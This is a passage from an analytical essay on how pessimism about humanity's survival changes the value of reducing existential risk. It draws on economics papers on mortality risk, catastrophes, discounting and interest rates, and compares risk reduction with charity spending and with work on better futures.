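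The probability matters when it affects how much a project can achieve. On the logistic curve, a push raises the chance of survival about 25 times as much when that chance is 50 per cent as when it is 1 per cent. The probability also matters when choosing whether to work on A or B, because a higher risk from A makes work on B less valuable. A commenter who works on setting priorities pointed out that it can determine whether an action helps or harms. The commenter would prefer reliable estimates to billions of dollars for reducing the risk, because governments and companies have to weigh the danger of an accident against the danger of letting someone else build AI first.

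Suppose a company could delay a powerful AI system by a year. The delay would halve the risk that its own system causes a catastrophe, but add two percentage points to the risk that a careless rival causes one. If the company's own risk is 1 per cent, the delay removes half a point and adds two, so total risk rises. If its own risk is 20 per cent, the delay removes ten points and adds two, so total risk falls. The two effects balance at 4 per cent. The company therefore needs a better estimate to make this decision if it puts its own risk between 1 and 10 per cent, but not if it is sure the risk is between 10 and 90 per cent.

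## How much to pay for safety when survival is unlikely

Even if we know how much an action would change the odds of survival, we still have to decide how much to give up for it. Low odds affect the answer, often in the opposite direction from what people expect.

In a puzzle devised by the economist Richard Zeckhauser, you are forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but you can pay to have one bullet removed. The gun holds four bullets in one version and a single bullet in the other. Removing a bullet lowers your chance of dying by the same amount, one sixth, in both versions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky discussed the puzzle in *Prospect Theory* (1979), their study of how people choose under risk. Most people feel that removing the only bullet is worth more. In *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (1996), Pratt and Zeckhauser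 argue that a rational person should pay more to remove one bullet of four.

### The dead-anyway effect

With four bullets in the gun, you will probably die, and if you do, the money you kept will be of little use to you. Even if you pay to remove one bullet, you still have a one-half chance of dying, so the payment costs you less than it seems to. It would cost you more if the gun held only one bullet, because you would probably live and miss the money.

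Suppose that your wealth is w, that being alive with it is worth √w to you, and that money means nothing to you once you are dead. If your chance of survival is s, your expected utility, or expected value to you, is s√w. The most you should pay for one more percentage point of survival is the sum m that leaves you exactly as well off as before:

(s + 0.01) × √(w − m) = s√w, and therefore m/w = 1 − (s/(s + 0.01))².

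| Chance of survival, before and after | Most you should pay, as a share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 90% → 91% | 2.2% |
| 50% → 51% | 3.9% |
| 10% → 11% | 17.4% |
| 1% → 2% | 75% |

The same formula solves the roulette puzzle. Removing one bullet of four raises your chance of survival from two sixths to three sixths and is worth about 56 per cent of your wealth. Removing the only bullet raises it from five sixths to one and is worth about 31 per cent.

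The result doesn't depend on the square root. *Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001) gives the general formula for someone who doesn't care about money after death. The rate at which this person will trade money for a small gain in survival is the value of being alive, divided by the product of the chance of survival and the value of an extra dollar while alive. Halving the chance of survival therefore doubles the rate.

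A higher risk of death raises what someone would pay for the same cut in risk only if money is worth less to them after death. Someone who cared as much about what their heirs received as about their own spending would pay the same whatever the starting risk. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's example, a person has wealth of 50 units and values an extra dollar after death a fifth as much as an extra dollar in life. Pratt and Zeckhauser calculate that this person would pay 15.7 units, or 31 per cent of their wealth, to cut a 25 per cent risk of death by 6.25 percentage points. If the risk started at 90 per cent, the same person would pay about 62 per cent of their wealth for the same cut.

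The amounts the standard model predicts are harder to believe than its prediction that people will pay more for safety when they are less likely to survive. *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19* (Hammitt 2020) applies the model to an American with $60,000 and a 99 per cent chance of surviving the year, who would pay about $1,000 to lower the risk of death by one in 10,000. On one common assumption about how payments vary with wealth, that person would pay more than $48,000 to remove the whole 1 per cent risk. If their chance of surviving were only 50 per cent, they would pay about $58,000 to raise it by one percentage point. Hammitt finds the $48,000 implausible because households with similar incomes spend about $54,000 a year on everything. But illness bankrupts many American families, so some people do give up most of what they have for their health.

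What Pratt and Zeckhauser call the high-payment effect works in the opposite direction, reducing how much people will pay. Someone who pays a lot for safety becomes poorer, so each further dollar matters more to them. A community beside a toxic waste dump might together pay $1 million to remove a risk that would kill 0.1 people on average, but hardly anyone facing that whole one-in-ten risk alone would pay so much. In their calculations, either effect can be larger. The dead-anyway effect is stronger when the initial risk is high and the reduction is small, which is roughly how a pessimist sees most work on existential risk.

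### Why bother, if something else will kill you?

Adding a second danger to the single one considered so far has the opposite effect, because it makes protection against the first less valuable. If you expect to die of cancer this year, then even if a better seat belt saves you in a crash, you will probably die of the cancer soon after. Economists call this the why-bother effect, and it is the trustee's objection to work on B applied to your own safety.

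*Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001) finds that, under reasonable assumptions, a background risk of death lowers what people will pay to reduce a different one. The drop can be substantial when the background risk is large and is negligible when it is small. This is compatible with Pratt and Zeckhauser's result, even though somebody is likely to die in both cases, because their person pays to reduce the high risk itself.

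The running case has both kinds of payment. Treat humanity as one person with the square-root utility above and no use for money after death. Cutting A from 90 to 89 per cent raises the chance of surviving A from 10 to 11 per cent, so it is worth 17.4 per cent of wealth. Cutting B from 5 to 4 per cent raises the chance of surviving both dangers only from 9.5 to 9.6 per cent. The most that is worth paying for this is

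1 − (0.095/0.096)² = 2.1 per cent of wealth.

Without A, the same work on B would raise the chance of survival from 95 to 96 per cent and would be worth 1 − (0.95/0.96)², which is also 2.1 per cent. A makes the benefit ten times smaller, but it also makes a dollar ten times less likely to be useful, so the two effects cancel exactly.

The two effects stop cancelling once money has some value after death. With Pratt and Zeckhauser's utility function, in which money keeps a fifth of its importance after death, a person would pay 5.2 per cent of their wealth for the cut in B if A doesn't exist, and 1.8 per cent if A is 90 per cent likely. The payment now costs them something even if A strikes, so the why-bother effect is the larger one. If A is only 1 per cent likely, the payment hardly changes, as Eeckhoudt and Hammitt found for small background risks.

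The balance between the two effects therefore depends on what the money is worth if you die. When one person dies, it is usually still worth something because heirs inherit it. Extinction leaves no heirs, which might suggest that the two effects cancel exactly and that a 90 per cent risk from A is no reason to spend less on B.

That conclusion would hold only for money that people would otherwise keep until the danger had passed, and most money has earlier uses. If you could spend it on a holiday next week, before anyone pulls the trigger, you would enjoy the holiday whether or not you survived. By giving it up, you lose the same amount of enjoyment at any odds, so the dead-anyway effect disappears. The why-bother effect remains in full, so work on B loses nine tenths of its value. The foundation is mostly in this position, since the medicines it buys this year help people this year. A government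 choosing between spending on safety and saving in a pension fund for 2070 is closer to Pratt and Zeckhauser's case.

### Whose money it is

Pratt and Zeckhauser do not think that governments should spend as a desperate patient would. Suppose one programme adds one percentage point to the survival chances of 100 patients who each have a 10 per cent chance of living, and another does the same for 100 drivers who each have a 90 per cent chance. Each programme saves one life on average. If everyone has the square-root utility, the patients would pay about eight times as much as the drivers, because they will probably die and their money is nearly useless to them. But the government is spending taxpayers' money, and most taxpayers will survive and have use for it.

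To work out what the government should do, Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before they knew how rich they would be or what risks they would face. If everyone turned out equally rich and the lives saved were equally long and good, people would want public money to save as many lives as possible, wherever the risks fell. The government should therefore correct what people are willing to pay by removing the dead-anyway effect.

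Insurance could in principle have the same effect. Pratt and Zeckhauser show that if people could insure in advance against facing high risk, the total they would pay for safety would not depend on how the risk was spread among them. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, likewise trace the dead-anyway effect to missing markets for life insurance and annuities. An annuity pays its holders for as long as they live, using the money of those who die early to pay those who live longer.

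Neither remedy works for extinction. An annuity cannot move money from the dead to the living when everyone lives or everyone dies. The correction for public spending does not apply either, because no group of taxpayers is safer than the rest. Money saved for after the danger is worth less to everybody. A country that faced a 90 per cent risk of extinction would therefore have good reason to run down its long-term savings to pay for safety, even though it should not base its health budget on what one desperate patient would pay.

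### When other catastrophes make prevention worth more

Societies also face disasters that leave most people alive but poorer, and these affect each other very differently from disasters that kill most people. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) treats dangers such as nuclear terrorism and climate change as sudden falls in consumption, meaning what people have to live on. It measures the benefit of averting a disaster as the largest share of consumption that society would give up, now and forever, to avoid it.

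In the simplest example, people consume 1 unit today and would consume 1 unit later if no catastrophe struck. Two catastrophes will strike in between unless people avert them, and each would halve later consumption. Consuming C units has a value of −1/C, so the second halving loses more value than the first. The values are negative, but only the differences between them matter.

If people avert neither catastrophe, they consume 1 now and a quarter later, so the total value is −1 − 4 = −5. If they could avert one for nothing, they would consume a half later, and the total would be −1 − 2 = −3. Giving up a share x of consumption in both periods divides the total by 1 − x, so they would pay up to 40 per cent, because −3/0.6 = −5. If there were only one catastrophe, averting it would improve the total from −3 to −2, and they would pay up to 33 per cent. The second catastrophe raises what people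 would pay to avert the first because it will leave them poor, and poor people have more need of whatever the first would destroy.

Suppose averting either catastrophe costs 35 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 40 per cent people would pay, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

| Action | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
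| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting both is better than averting neither, but averting only one is best. Paying for the first project leaves people with 65 per cent of their consumption. The second would cost 35 per cent of that remainder, but its additional benefit is worth only 33 per cent of it. The usual test goes wrong because it evaluates each project as if nobody had paid for the other.

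Dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then considering the rest is also a mistake. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes. Averting the first is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Averting either of the other two is worth three eighths and costs a fifth. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first. Averting all three would be better than that, but the best plan is to avert only the two smaller ones. Their general rule is that benefits, measured in utility, add up while costs multiply.

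Many small dangers can cause the same problem. If averting each one is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent, society should avert only 17 of them, or only six if people are much more averse to losing consumption.

These results depend on that aversion, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. It is 2 in the two-catastrophe example and 0.5 for the square-root utility used earlier. A background catastrophe lowers the value of averting another by leaving less consumption to lose, but raises it by making each remaining unit matter more. The second effect is larger only when relative risk aversion is above 1. With square-root utility, people in the same example would pay 27 per cent to avert a lone catastrophe and only 23 per cent with the other in the background. Martin and Pindyck note that economists who study finance and growth usually put relative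 risk aversion between 2 and 5.

Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, apply the method to seven real dangers, using what they call rough numbers. With risk aversion of 2, society would pay 12.5 per cent of consumption to avert a "mega-virus" if that were the only danger, and 15.9 per cent given the other six. It would pay about 34 per cent to avert all seven, well below the total of the separate figures, which add up to 46 per cent. By their rule, it should avert all but climate change and earthquakes. With risk aversion of 4, it should avert only the virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism and floods. Whether to avert climate change thus depends on one disputed parameter, so the method is better at exposing bad reasoning than at choosing a government's priorities.

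### When the catastrophes kill people

Their early models counted only lost consumption, even for an epidemic, but Martin and Pindyck (2020) add deaths in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*. The influenza of 1918–19 killed perhaps 4 to 5 per cent of people in Europe and the United States but hardly changed what the survivors consumed. To compare deaths with economic losses, Martin and Pindyck use the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death. Studies of risky jobs and similar choices put it at around seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime. With risk aversion of 2, one person's death is then as bad as a permanent fall of about 88 per cent in that person's consumption.

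On these assumptions, a society would give up more than 10 per cent of its consumption to eliminate major pandemics. Each type of danger still makes averting the other more valuable. In the 2017 version, society would pay 12.5 per cent of consumption to avert nuclear terrorism if that were the only threat, and 15.3 per cent if it also faced a virus that has a 2 per cent chance of striking each year and kills 5 per cent of people on average. The value of averting the virus falls from 27 to 13 per cent of consumption if the model values a life at three times lifetime consumption instead of seven.

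A background risk of extinction makes precautions less valuable. In these models, more danger seems to make every precaution more valuable, but most people in them survive and go on needing things. The society described earlier would pay 33 per cent to avert a single catastrophe that halves later consumption. If it also faces a 90 per cent chance that everyone dies before the later date, the most it should pay falls to about 8 per cent, because in nine cases out of ten nobody would be left to benefit from the higher consumption.

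So a pessimist's reasons for reducing other risks depend greatly on whether they expect ruin or extinction. Expecting a nuclear war that leaves hungry survivors gives them more reason to protect harvests from other disasters, while expecting a war that leaves no survivors gives them less.

### The Paradox of Doom

Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom*, mentioned earlier for its claim that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, reaches that claim through people's patience. People generally care less about a benefit the longer they have to wait for it, partly because they may die first. Suppose a person has a chance m of dying in any year from ordinary causes, and humanity has a chance M of going extinct. Someone who cares only about their own life should multiply the value of next year's consumption by

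(1 − M) × (1 − m),

and multiply by it again for each further year. Economists call this number a discount factor. In this selfish case, it makes no difference to the person which kind of death comes.

People who care about their descendants as much as about themselves have less reason to discount the future, because their descendants can enjoy what they save. The birth rate b multiplies the selfish discount factor, (1 − m)(1 − M), by 1 + b. If births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1, so the family's discount factor is 1 − M. The extinction risk M still counts because having more children doesn't protect against an event that would kill them too. With an ordinary death rate m of 1 per cent a year and an extinction risk M of 0.1 per cent, the selfish discount factor is about 0.989 and the family's is 0.999.

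Growiec and Prettner find that M enters in the same way when a planner adds up everyone's welfare and when only copies of a given gene are valued. A child carries about half of each parent's genes, so in the second case births only partly offset ordinary deaths, and they don't offset extinction at all.

Small yearly risks have large effects over long periods. If M is 0.1 per cent a year, a benefit 50 years away keeps 0.999^50, or 95 per cent, of its value. If M is 2 per cent, it keeps only 36 per cent. The discount depends on the risk people believe they face, so a convincing warning could lead them to value future benefits less even if it were wrong. Growiec and Prettner therefore fear a trap in which learning of the danger makes it harder for a society to escape.

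#### Does impatience mean less prevention?

The argument is sound for projects unrelated to extinction. A forest that will be ready to cut in 50 years is a worse investment if there may be nobody to cut it. Work to prevent extinction is different because a higher M also means more risk to remove.

The table shows the value of several kinds of prevention under the Simple Model, with years in place of centuries. Values are measured in years of the world as it is.

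| What the programme does | Value if M is 0.1% a year | Value if M is 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth of this year's risk | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Takes 0.01 percentage points off this year's risk | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Removes a tenth of the risk in a single year, 50 years from now | 0.095 | 0.036 |
| Removes a tenth of the risk in every year | 111 | 5.6 |

The paradox disappears in the first row because the starting risk cancels out of a relative reduction, as it did with centuries. In the other rows, Growiec and Prettner are right that the incentive falls. Impatience most directly reduces the value of a programme that takes 50 years to work, because humanity has to survive those 50 years before the protection begins. Pessimists who accept the model should therefore prefer quick measures to slow ones, rather than simply do less.

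Growiec and Prettner concede one exception. If people believed that an intervention would lower M, they could approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. They mention pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities and some lines of safety research as possible examples. If people believed that a treaty would permanently cut M from 2 to 0.1 per cent a year, the expected future would grow from about 50 years to about 1,000, and benefits 50 years away would again keep 95 per cent of their value.

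This exception is very large, because anyone who expects a programme to prevent extinction also expects it to lower M. The paradox can still explain why people are reluctant to pay for other kinds of long-term projects, or for prevention they doubt will work. The second kind of reluctance is close to hopelessness as defined at the start. The remedy for it is better evidence that the programme works, and there is no need to hide the danger for fear of making people impatient.

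Growiec and Prettner's other work fits this reading. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026) considers a benevolent planner who chooses how much to spend on preventing extinction by AI. The planner discounts the future for the chance of extinction, but also knows that spending lowers that chance, and would pay large sums to reduce even a small risk. If the risk could not be brought to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop the most powerful systems at all.

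The effect may also be small compared with people's existing impatience. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 per cent a year on average. At that rate, a benefit 50 years away is worth less than a millionth of its full value, and an extra 2 per cent a year makes no practical difference. Models of whole economies typically use a rate of about 5 per cent. A benefit 50 years away is then worth about 9 per cent of its full value with no risk of extinction, and about 3 per cent if M is 2 per cent.

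### Do people who fear the end save less?

*The Paradox of Doom* is a theoretical paper with no data on how people behave. The nearest evidence comes from the Cold War, when many people thought a nuclear war was likely. If they discounted the future for that reason, we would expect them to have saved less.

The economist Joel Slemrod looked for this effect in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986). He compared changes in the American private saving rate after the Second World War with changes in the Doomsday Clock, which he used as a measure of the perceived threat. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets the clock closer to midnight when its experts think the danger has grown. Slemrod found that Americans tended to save less when the clock was closer to midnight. But the clock has moved only occasionally, and it reflects the views of experts, while households may have felt differently.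 Inflation, taxes and pensions also changed over those decades, and their effects are hard to separate from the effect of fear in a short series of yearly figures.

*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod 1990) compared countries instead, using surveys that asked people whether they expected a world war. Where the share of people who thought one likely was ten percentage points higher, the private saving rate was about 4.1 percentage points lower. That difference is suspiciously large, since it implies that a country where 40 per cent of people expected war would save about 12 points less of its income than one where 10 per cent did. Countries differ in many other ways that affect saving, and the comparison included so few countries that a handful of unusual ones could produce much of the result.

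*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1993) used survey answers from individual Americans as the Cold War was ending. People who had become less afraid of nuclear war were more likely to report saving more. This is better evidence because it links each person's fears to the same person's saving. It still doesn't show that reduced fear caused the saving, because someone who has just found a better job may feel more cheerful about the world and also have more money to put aside.

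All three studies found effects in the direction the theory predicts, but they concern saving, and people who save less don't necessarily do less to prevent a war. A frightened household might spend its money on a holiday or give it to a campaign for disarmament, and either would lower its savings.

### What interest rates suggest about AI

Financial markets offer a similar test for fears about AI. If many people expected to die soon, they would want to spend now, so lenders would demand more for waiting and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) would rise. A 2 per cent yearly chance of extinction should add about two percentage points to that rate, because a lender would want about $2 more on a one-year loan of $100 to make up for the chance of not being alive to be repaid.

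Halperin, Chow and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, pointed out that very good news about AI should also raise real interest rates, because people who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save today. The three economists judged that long-term real rates at the time were too low for markets to be expecting either extinction or explosive growth from AI within the next 30 years. In a later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they found that higher growth forecasts went together with higher long-term real rates in data from many countries, which supports the part of the theory about growth.

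*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at shorter periods, measuring how US bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. If each release had made investors more afraid of extinction, and nothing else had changed, yields should have risen. Andrews and Farboodi's explanation is that investors came to expect slower growth, or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely.

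Neither result is much evidence of how dangerous AI is. Doom and abundance push the rate in the same direction, so even a sharp rise would not show which of them investors expected. Government borrowing, central banks and ageing populations also move rates, and the bond study covers only a small number of releases. Investors who fear extinction also have trouble betting on it. They can profit if others come to share their fear while markets are still open, but nobody could pay them after extinction. The rates do suggest that, in the periods these economists studied, investors as a whole were not acting as if the world would soon end. If the Paradox of Doom exists, it would have had little effect in those periods because few investors seem to have been afraid.

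## Choosing between risk reduction and other uses of the money

If humanity's odds of survival are low, the medicines are worth less too. A child whom the foundation saves from malaria this year will die with everyone else if catastrophe A strikes. A fair comparison between ordinary aid and work on existential risk has to use the same odds of survival for both.

### What $100 million buys

Suppose that $100 million would cut either A or B by 0.01 percentage points, and count only the eight billion people alive today. A cut in A raises the odds of surviving both catastrophes by 95 per cent of its size, and a cut in B by 10 per cent. In expectation, work on A therefore saves

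0.0001 × 0.95 × 8 billion = 760,000 lives,

and work on B saves 80,000. At $5,000 a life, medicines would save 20,000 people, of whom only 9.5 per cent, or 1,900, would outlive both catastrophes.

Comparing 80,000 with 20,000 would understate the case for work on B, because the first figure excludes people whom A would kill anyway and the second includes them. If both figures count only people who would outlive both catastrophes, the comparison is 80,000 to 1,900, or about 42 to 1. If the risk from A were only 10 per cent, work on B would save 720,000 lives, and 17,100 of the people saved by medicines would outlive both catastrophes. Both numbers are nine times as high, so the ratio is still 42 to 1. Work on A would still save 760,000 lives, but its lead over medicines would shrink from 400 to 1 to about 44 to 1.

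This way of counting leaves out the years of life that aid gives people before a catastrophe. Suppose that A and B, if they happen, happen in 20 years. The medicines mostly save young children, who might live another 60 years if there were no catastrophe, so each child gains 20 years for certain and another 40 if humanity survives. That gives 20,000 × (20 + 0.095 × 40), or 476,000 years of life. Suppose also that people who escape a catastrophe live another 30 years on average. The table shows how many years of life $100 million buys if it has the assumed effect and if it has a smaller one.

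| Cut in A or B | Work on A | Work on B | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 22.8 million | 2.4 million | 476,000 |
| 0.001 points | 2.28 million | 240,000 | 476,000 |
| 0.00001 points | 22,800 | 2,400 | 476,000 |

In the top row, work on A buys about 48 times as many years as medicines, and work on B about five times as many. The middle row applies 80,000 Hours' guess of $100 billion for one percentage point, assuming returns are proportional to spending. There, medicines do better than work on B but worse than work on A. In the bottom row, where the effect is a thousand times smaller than first assumed, medicines buy about 20 times as many years as work on A. The foundation should choose medicines over work on A if its money would cut A by less than about 0.0002 points, and over work on B if it would cut B by less than about 0.002 points.

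Counting the early years also means that pessimism about A weakens the case for work on B. With A at 10 per cent, work on B in the top row would add about 20 times as many years as medicines, compared with five times when A is at 90 per cent. The trustee who objected to work on B was therefore partly right, because medicines do some of their good before A arrives and work on B does not. This advantage depends on how long people have before the catastrophes. If they were due in two years instead of 20, medicines would add only about 150,000 years, though the foundation would also have very little time to prevent anything.

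The figure of $5,000 a life is still reasonable. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, gives the average cost of saving a life through grants made between 2022 and 2024 as $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for bed nets. At these prices, $100 million saves between about 18,000 and 29,000 people, which would not change any of the rankings in the table. The next $100 million might do less good per dollar than the average grant, but there is far more evidence for these figures than for any estimate of how much a given sum reduces existential risk.

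### The case from people alive now

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations don't matter at all. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives a risk of at least 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over a decade. On those estimates, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

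Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, that reduction saves 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, reduces it to $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test even if only their interests count.

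The weak point is the assumption that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and their own best estimate is five times higher. But nobody has measured the reduction, and the measures would fail the test if it were less than about 0.06 points.

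Passing this test is also much easier than beating the best charities. The measures cost about $2.2 million for each American life saved, well below the lowest official value of a life, $7 million. If they save at least five million people worldwide, they cost at most $80,000 a life, or $16,000 on the higher estimate, but GiveWell's charities save lives for a fraction of that. A donor who counts only people alive now, and counts them equally wherever they live, should prefer the charities to the package as a whole, though some measures may be much better than the average.

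#### Where pessimism matters

The benefit in this calculation comes from the 0.1 percentage points of risk removed, so a total risk higher than 17 per cent would not increase it and would reduce it only slightly. Pessimism matters to two other premises: that the money can achieve the reduction, and that the people saved will go on to live normal lives.

The second premise is surprisingly robust. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, someone who would otherwise live another 40 years can still expect about 38, even though that level of risk destroys most of the value of the distant future in the Simple Model. The risk would have to be much higher to make a large difference to people alive now. At 10 per cent a year, the same person can expect only about nine years.

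The contents of the package matter more. In Shulman and Thornley's estimate, about $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs goes on preventing and detecting disease, while AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion. Suppose AI is catastrophe A, with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone within the decade, and all the money reduces only the risk from disease. Cutting that risk by 0.1 percentage points would improve the odds of survival by just 0.01 points. The benefit would fall to about $65 billion, far below the cost. A government that believed this should fund the AI measures first, and could not justify the rest of the package by its effect on extinction risk.

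It might still justify them by their effect on smaller epidemics. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, more than their disease measures cost. Like the foundation's medicines, these measures would provide some of their benefits before any larger catastrophe.

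### The asteroid estimate

The case for putting the distant future first needs different evidence. Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that the best ways to help the far future do many times more good than anything we can do for the next hundred years. Their benchmark for the near future is bed nets, at about $4,000 per life saved. One of their main examples for the far future is asteroid detection, at an estimated $0.14 per life.

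Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, shows how such estimates work. The cost of saving a life is

cost ÷ (chance of an impact × lives at stake × chance that warning prevents the deaths).

Newberry puts the total cost of past asteroid searches at $600 million and assumes a one-in-20 chance that early warning would prevent the deaths from an impact. For asteroids between one and ten kilometres wide, the chance of an impact in a century is about one in 5,000, and an impact might kill 1.9 billion people. The searches would then cost about $31,600 per life saved, without counting the risk of extinction. For larger asteroids, the chance of an impact in a century is one in 1.5 million, and Newberry assumes that one such impact in 100 would end humanity. If the future on Earth holds 10^14 lives, the cost is $18,000 per life saved.

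Both figures are well above what the best charities need. With these inputs, a cost of fourteen cents would require a future of about 10^19 lives. Humanity would probably have to leave the Earth or create conscious computers to reach that number.

Newberry also estimates that finding the remaining asteroids would cost $1.2 billion, or $75,000 per life if extinction is left out and $1,800 if it is counted. On the second measure, the remaining search looks ten times more cost-effective than the completed one. But these estimates leave out the one-in-20 chance that a warning would help, and including it raises them to about $1.5 million and $36,000.

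Pessimism about survival reduces the number of lives at stake. Newberry's figure of 10^14 lives is based on ten billion people in each of 10,000 centuries. A single danger with a 90 per cent chance of ending humanity first would raise the cost per life from $18,000 to $180,000. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect about four more centuries, and the cost rises to about $45 million per life. Nearly all the value of the search would then come from protecting people from smaller impacts in the near future.

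Greaves and MacAskill answer the first kind of pessimism by pointing out that even a 50 per cent chance of no future people only halves the expected number, while a 1 per cent chance of a much larger future can multiply it by 100. But this answer relies on a very unlikely future. With Newberry's inputs, a chance of about one in 80 million that humanity fills the solar system would be enough to reach fourteen cents.

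### Acting on tiny probabilities

Many people think something has gone wrong when such a small probability controls a decision. In a story by Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers Pascal an enormous reward tomorrow in return for his wallet today. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Thorstad's post *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes an argument with the same structure, in which Bentham's Bulldog gives a 0.01 per cent chance to a future of 10^52 happy people and concludes that reducing existential risk by one part in 10^20 would create 10^28 extra lives. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their own argument may depend on how we should treat very small probabilities.

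The foundation's calculation also involves a small probability, though a less troubling one. Cutting A by 0.01 points gives the foundation about one chance in 10,500 of saving everyone, and safety officials routinely put a value on reductions of about one in 10,000 in a person's risk of death. But a new road barrier that gives a million drivers such a reduction will almost certainly save some of them, while the foundation's work on A will very probably save nobody. Donors who want to be confident of helping someone therefore have a reason to choose medicines, even though work on A saves more people on average.

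That reason is much weaker for society as a whole. If a thousand foundations each removed 0.01 points from A, together they would raise the odds of survival by 9.5 percentage points, but if they all ignored chances of one in 10,000, none of them would act. This argument doesn't support the bet on filling the solar system, because if that future is impossible, a thousand grants that depend on it will all fail to bring it about.

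### Surviving or flourishing

Someone who cares about the distant future can also try to make it better instead of more likely. MacAskill compares the two in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). The value of the future is

S × F,

where S is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century and F is how good we expect the future to be if we do, as a share of the best future we could realistically achieve.

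In MacAskill's example, the chance of survival (S) is 80 per cent and the value of the future if we survive (F) is 10 per cent of the best possible, so the future's expected value is 8 per cent. Making survival certain would raise that to 10 per cent, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, with survival still at 80 per cent, would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

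This result depends heavily on good odds of survival. The table gives the same ratio for other odds. A ratio above 1 means there is more to gain from a better future than from better odds of survival, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite.

| Odds of survival (S) | Ratio if F is 10% | Ratio if F is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 171 | 19 |
| 80% | 36 | 4 |
| 50% | 9 | 1 |
| 9.5% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The ratio is 1 when S equals F. An extra percentage point of survival is worth more when the future would be good, and an extra point of quality is worth more when people are likely to survive, so it is better to work on whichever of the two is lower. Improving the future is therefore usually the better choice for an optimist about survival, and reducing risk is usually better for a pessimist. But a pessimist who puts survival at 9.5 per cent and F at only 1 per cent would still gain about ten times as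 much from an extra point of quality as from an extra point of survival.

MacAskill's estimate of F is low because he compares the future with the best that people could achieve. A world that had solved today's worst problems could still fall far short of that, just as a medieval peasant's idea of plenty falls short of modern life. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* uses this gap to criticise Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule makes most sense if nearly every future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible.

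#### Worlds that need saving

Low survival odds may also be evidence that the future would be poor. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives an example in which our world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and an F of 19 per cent, while a badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and an F of 1 per cent. On average, the risk is 20 per cent and F is 10 per cent. But if somebody's work prevents a catastrophe, the chance that this is the badly run world rises to 95 per cent, and the expected F falls to 1.9 per cent. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth only about a fifth of what it would be worth if F were 10 per cent.

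How much this should worry a pessimist depends on why the odds are poor. If governments are reckless and corrupt, survivors may live under the same governments. But if the cause is one unusually dangerous technology, survival might lead to a very good future. Forethought gives an example in which efficient AI makes both a takeover and a very good future more likely, though on balance it finds the argument about badly run worlds stronger.

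The ratios in the table also don't measure what a dollar can achieve, and Forethought thinks this is where its case is most likely to fail. One foundation can pay for protective equipment or research into AI safety, but better rules for governing space or for the rights of digital beings require many governments to agree. Such work may also take years to have any effect, which is a serious problem if A is close. And people alive today have more to gain from surviving the next few decades than from a distant civilisation reaching 20 per cent of its potential instead of 10.

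### If the future might be bad

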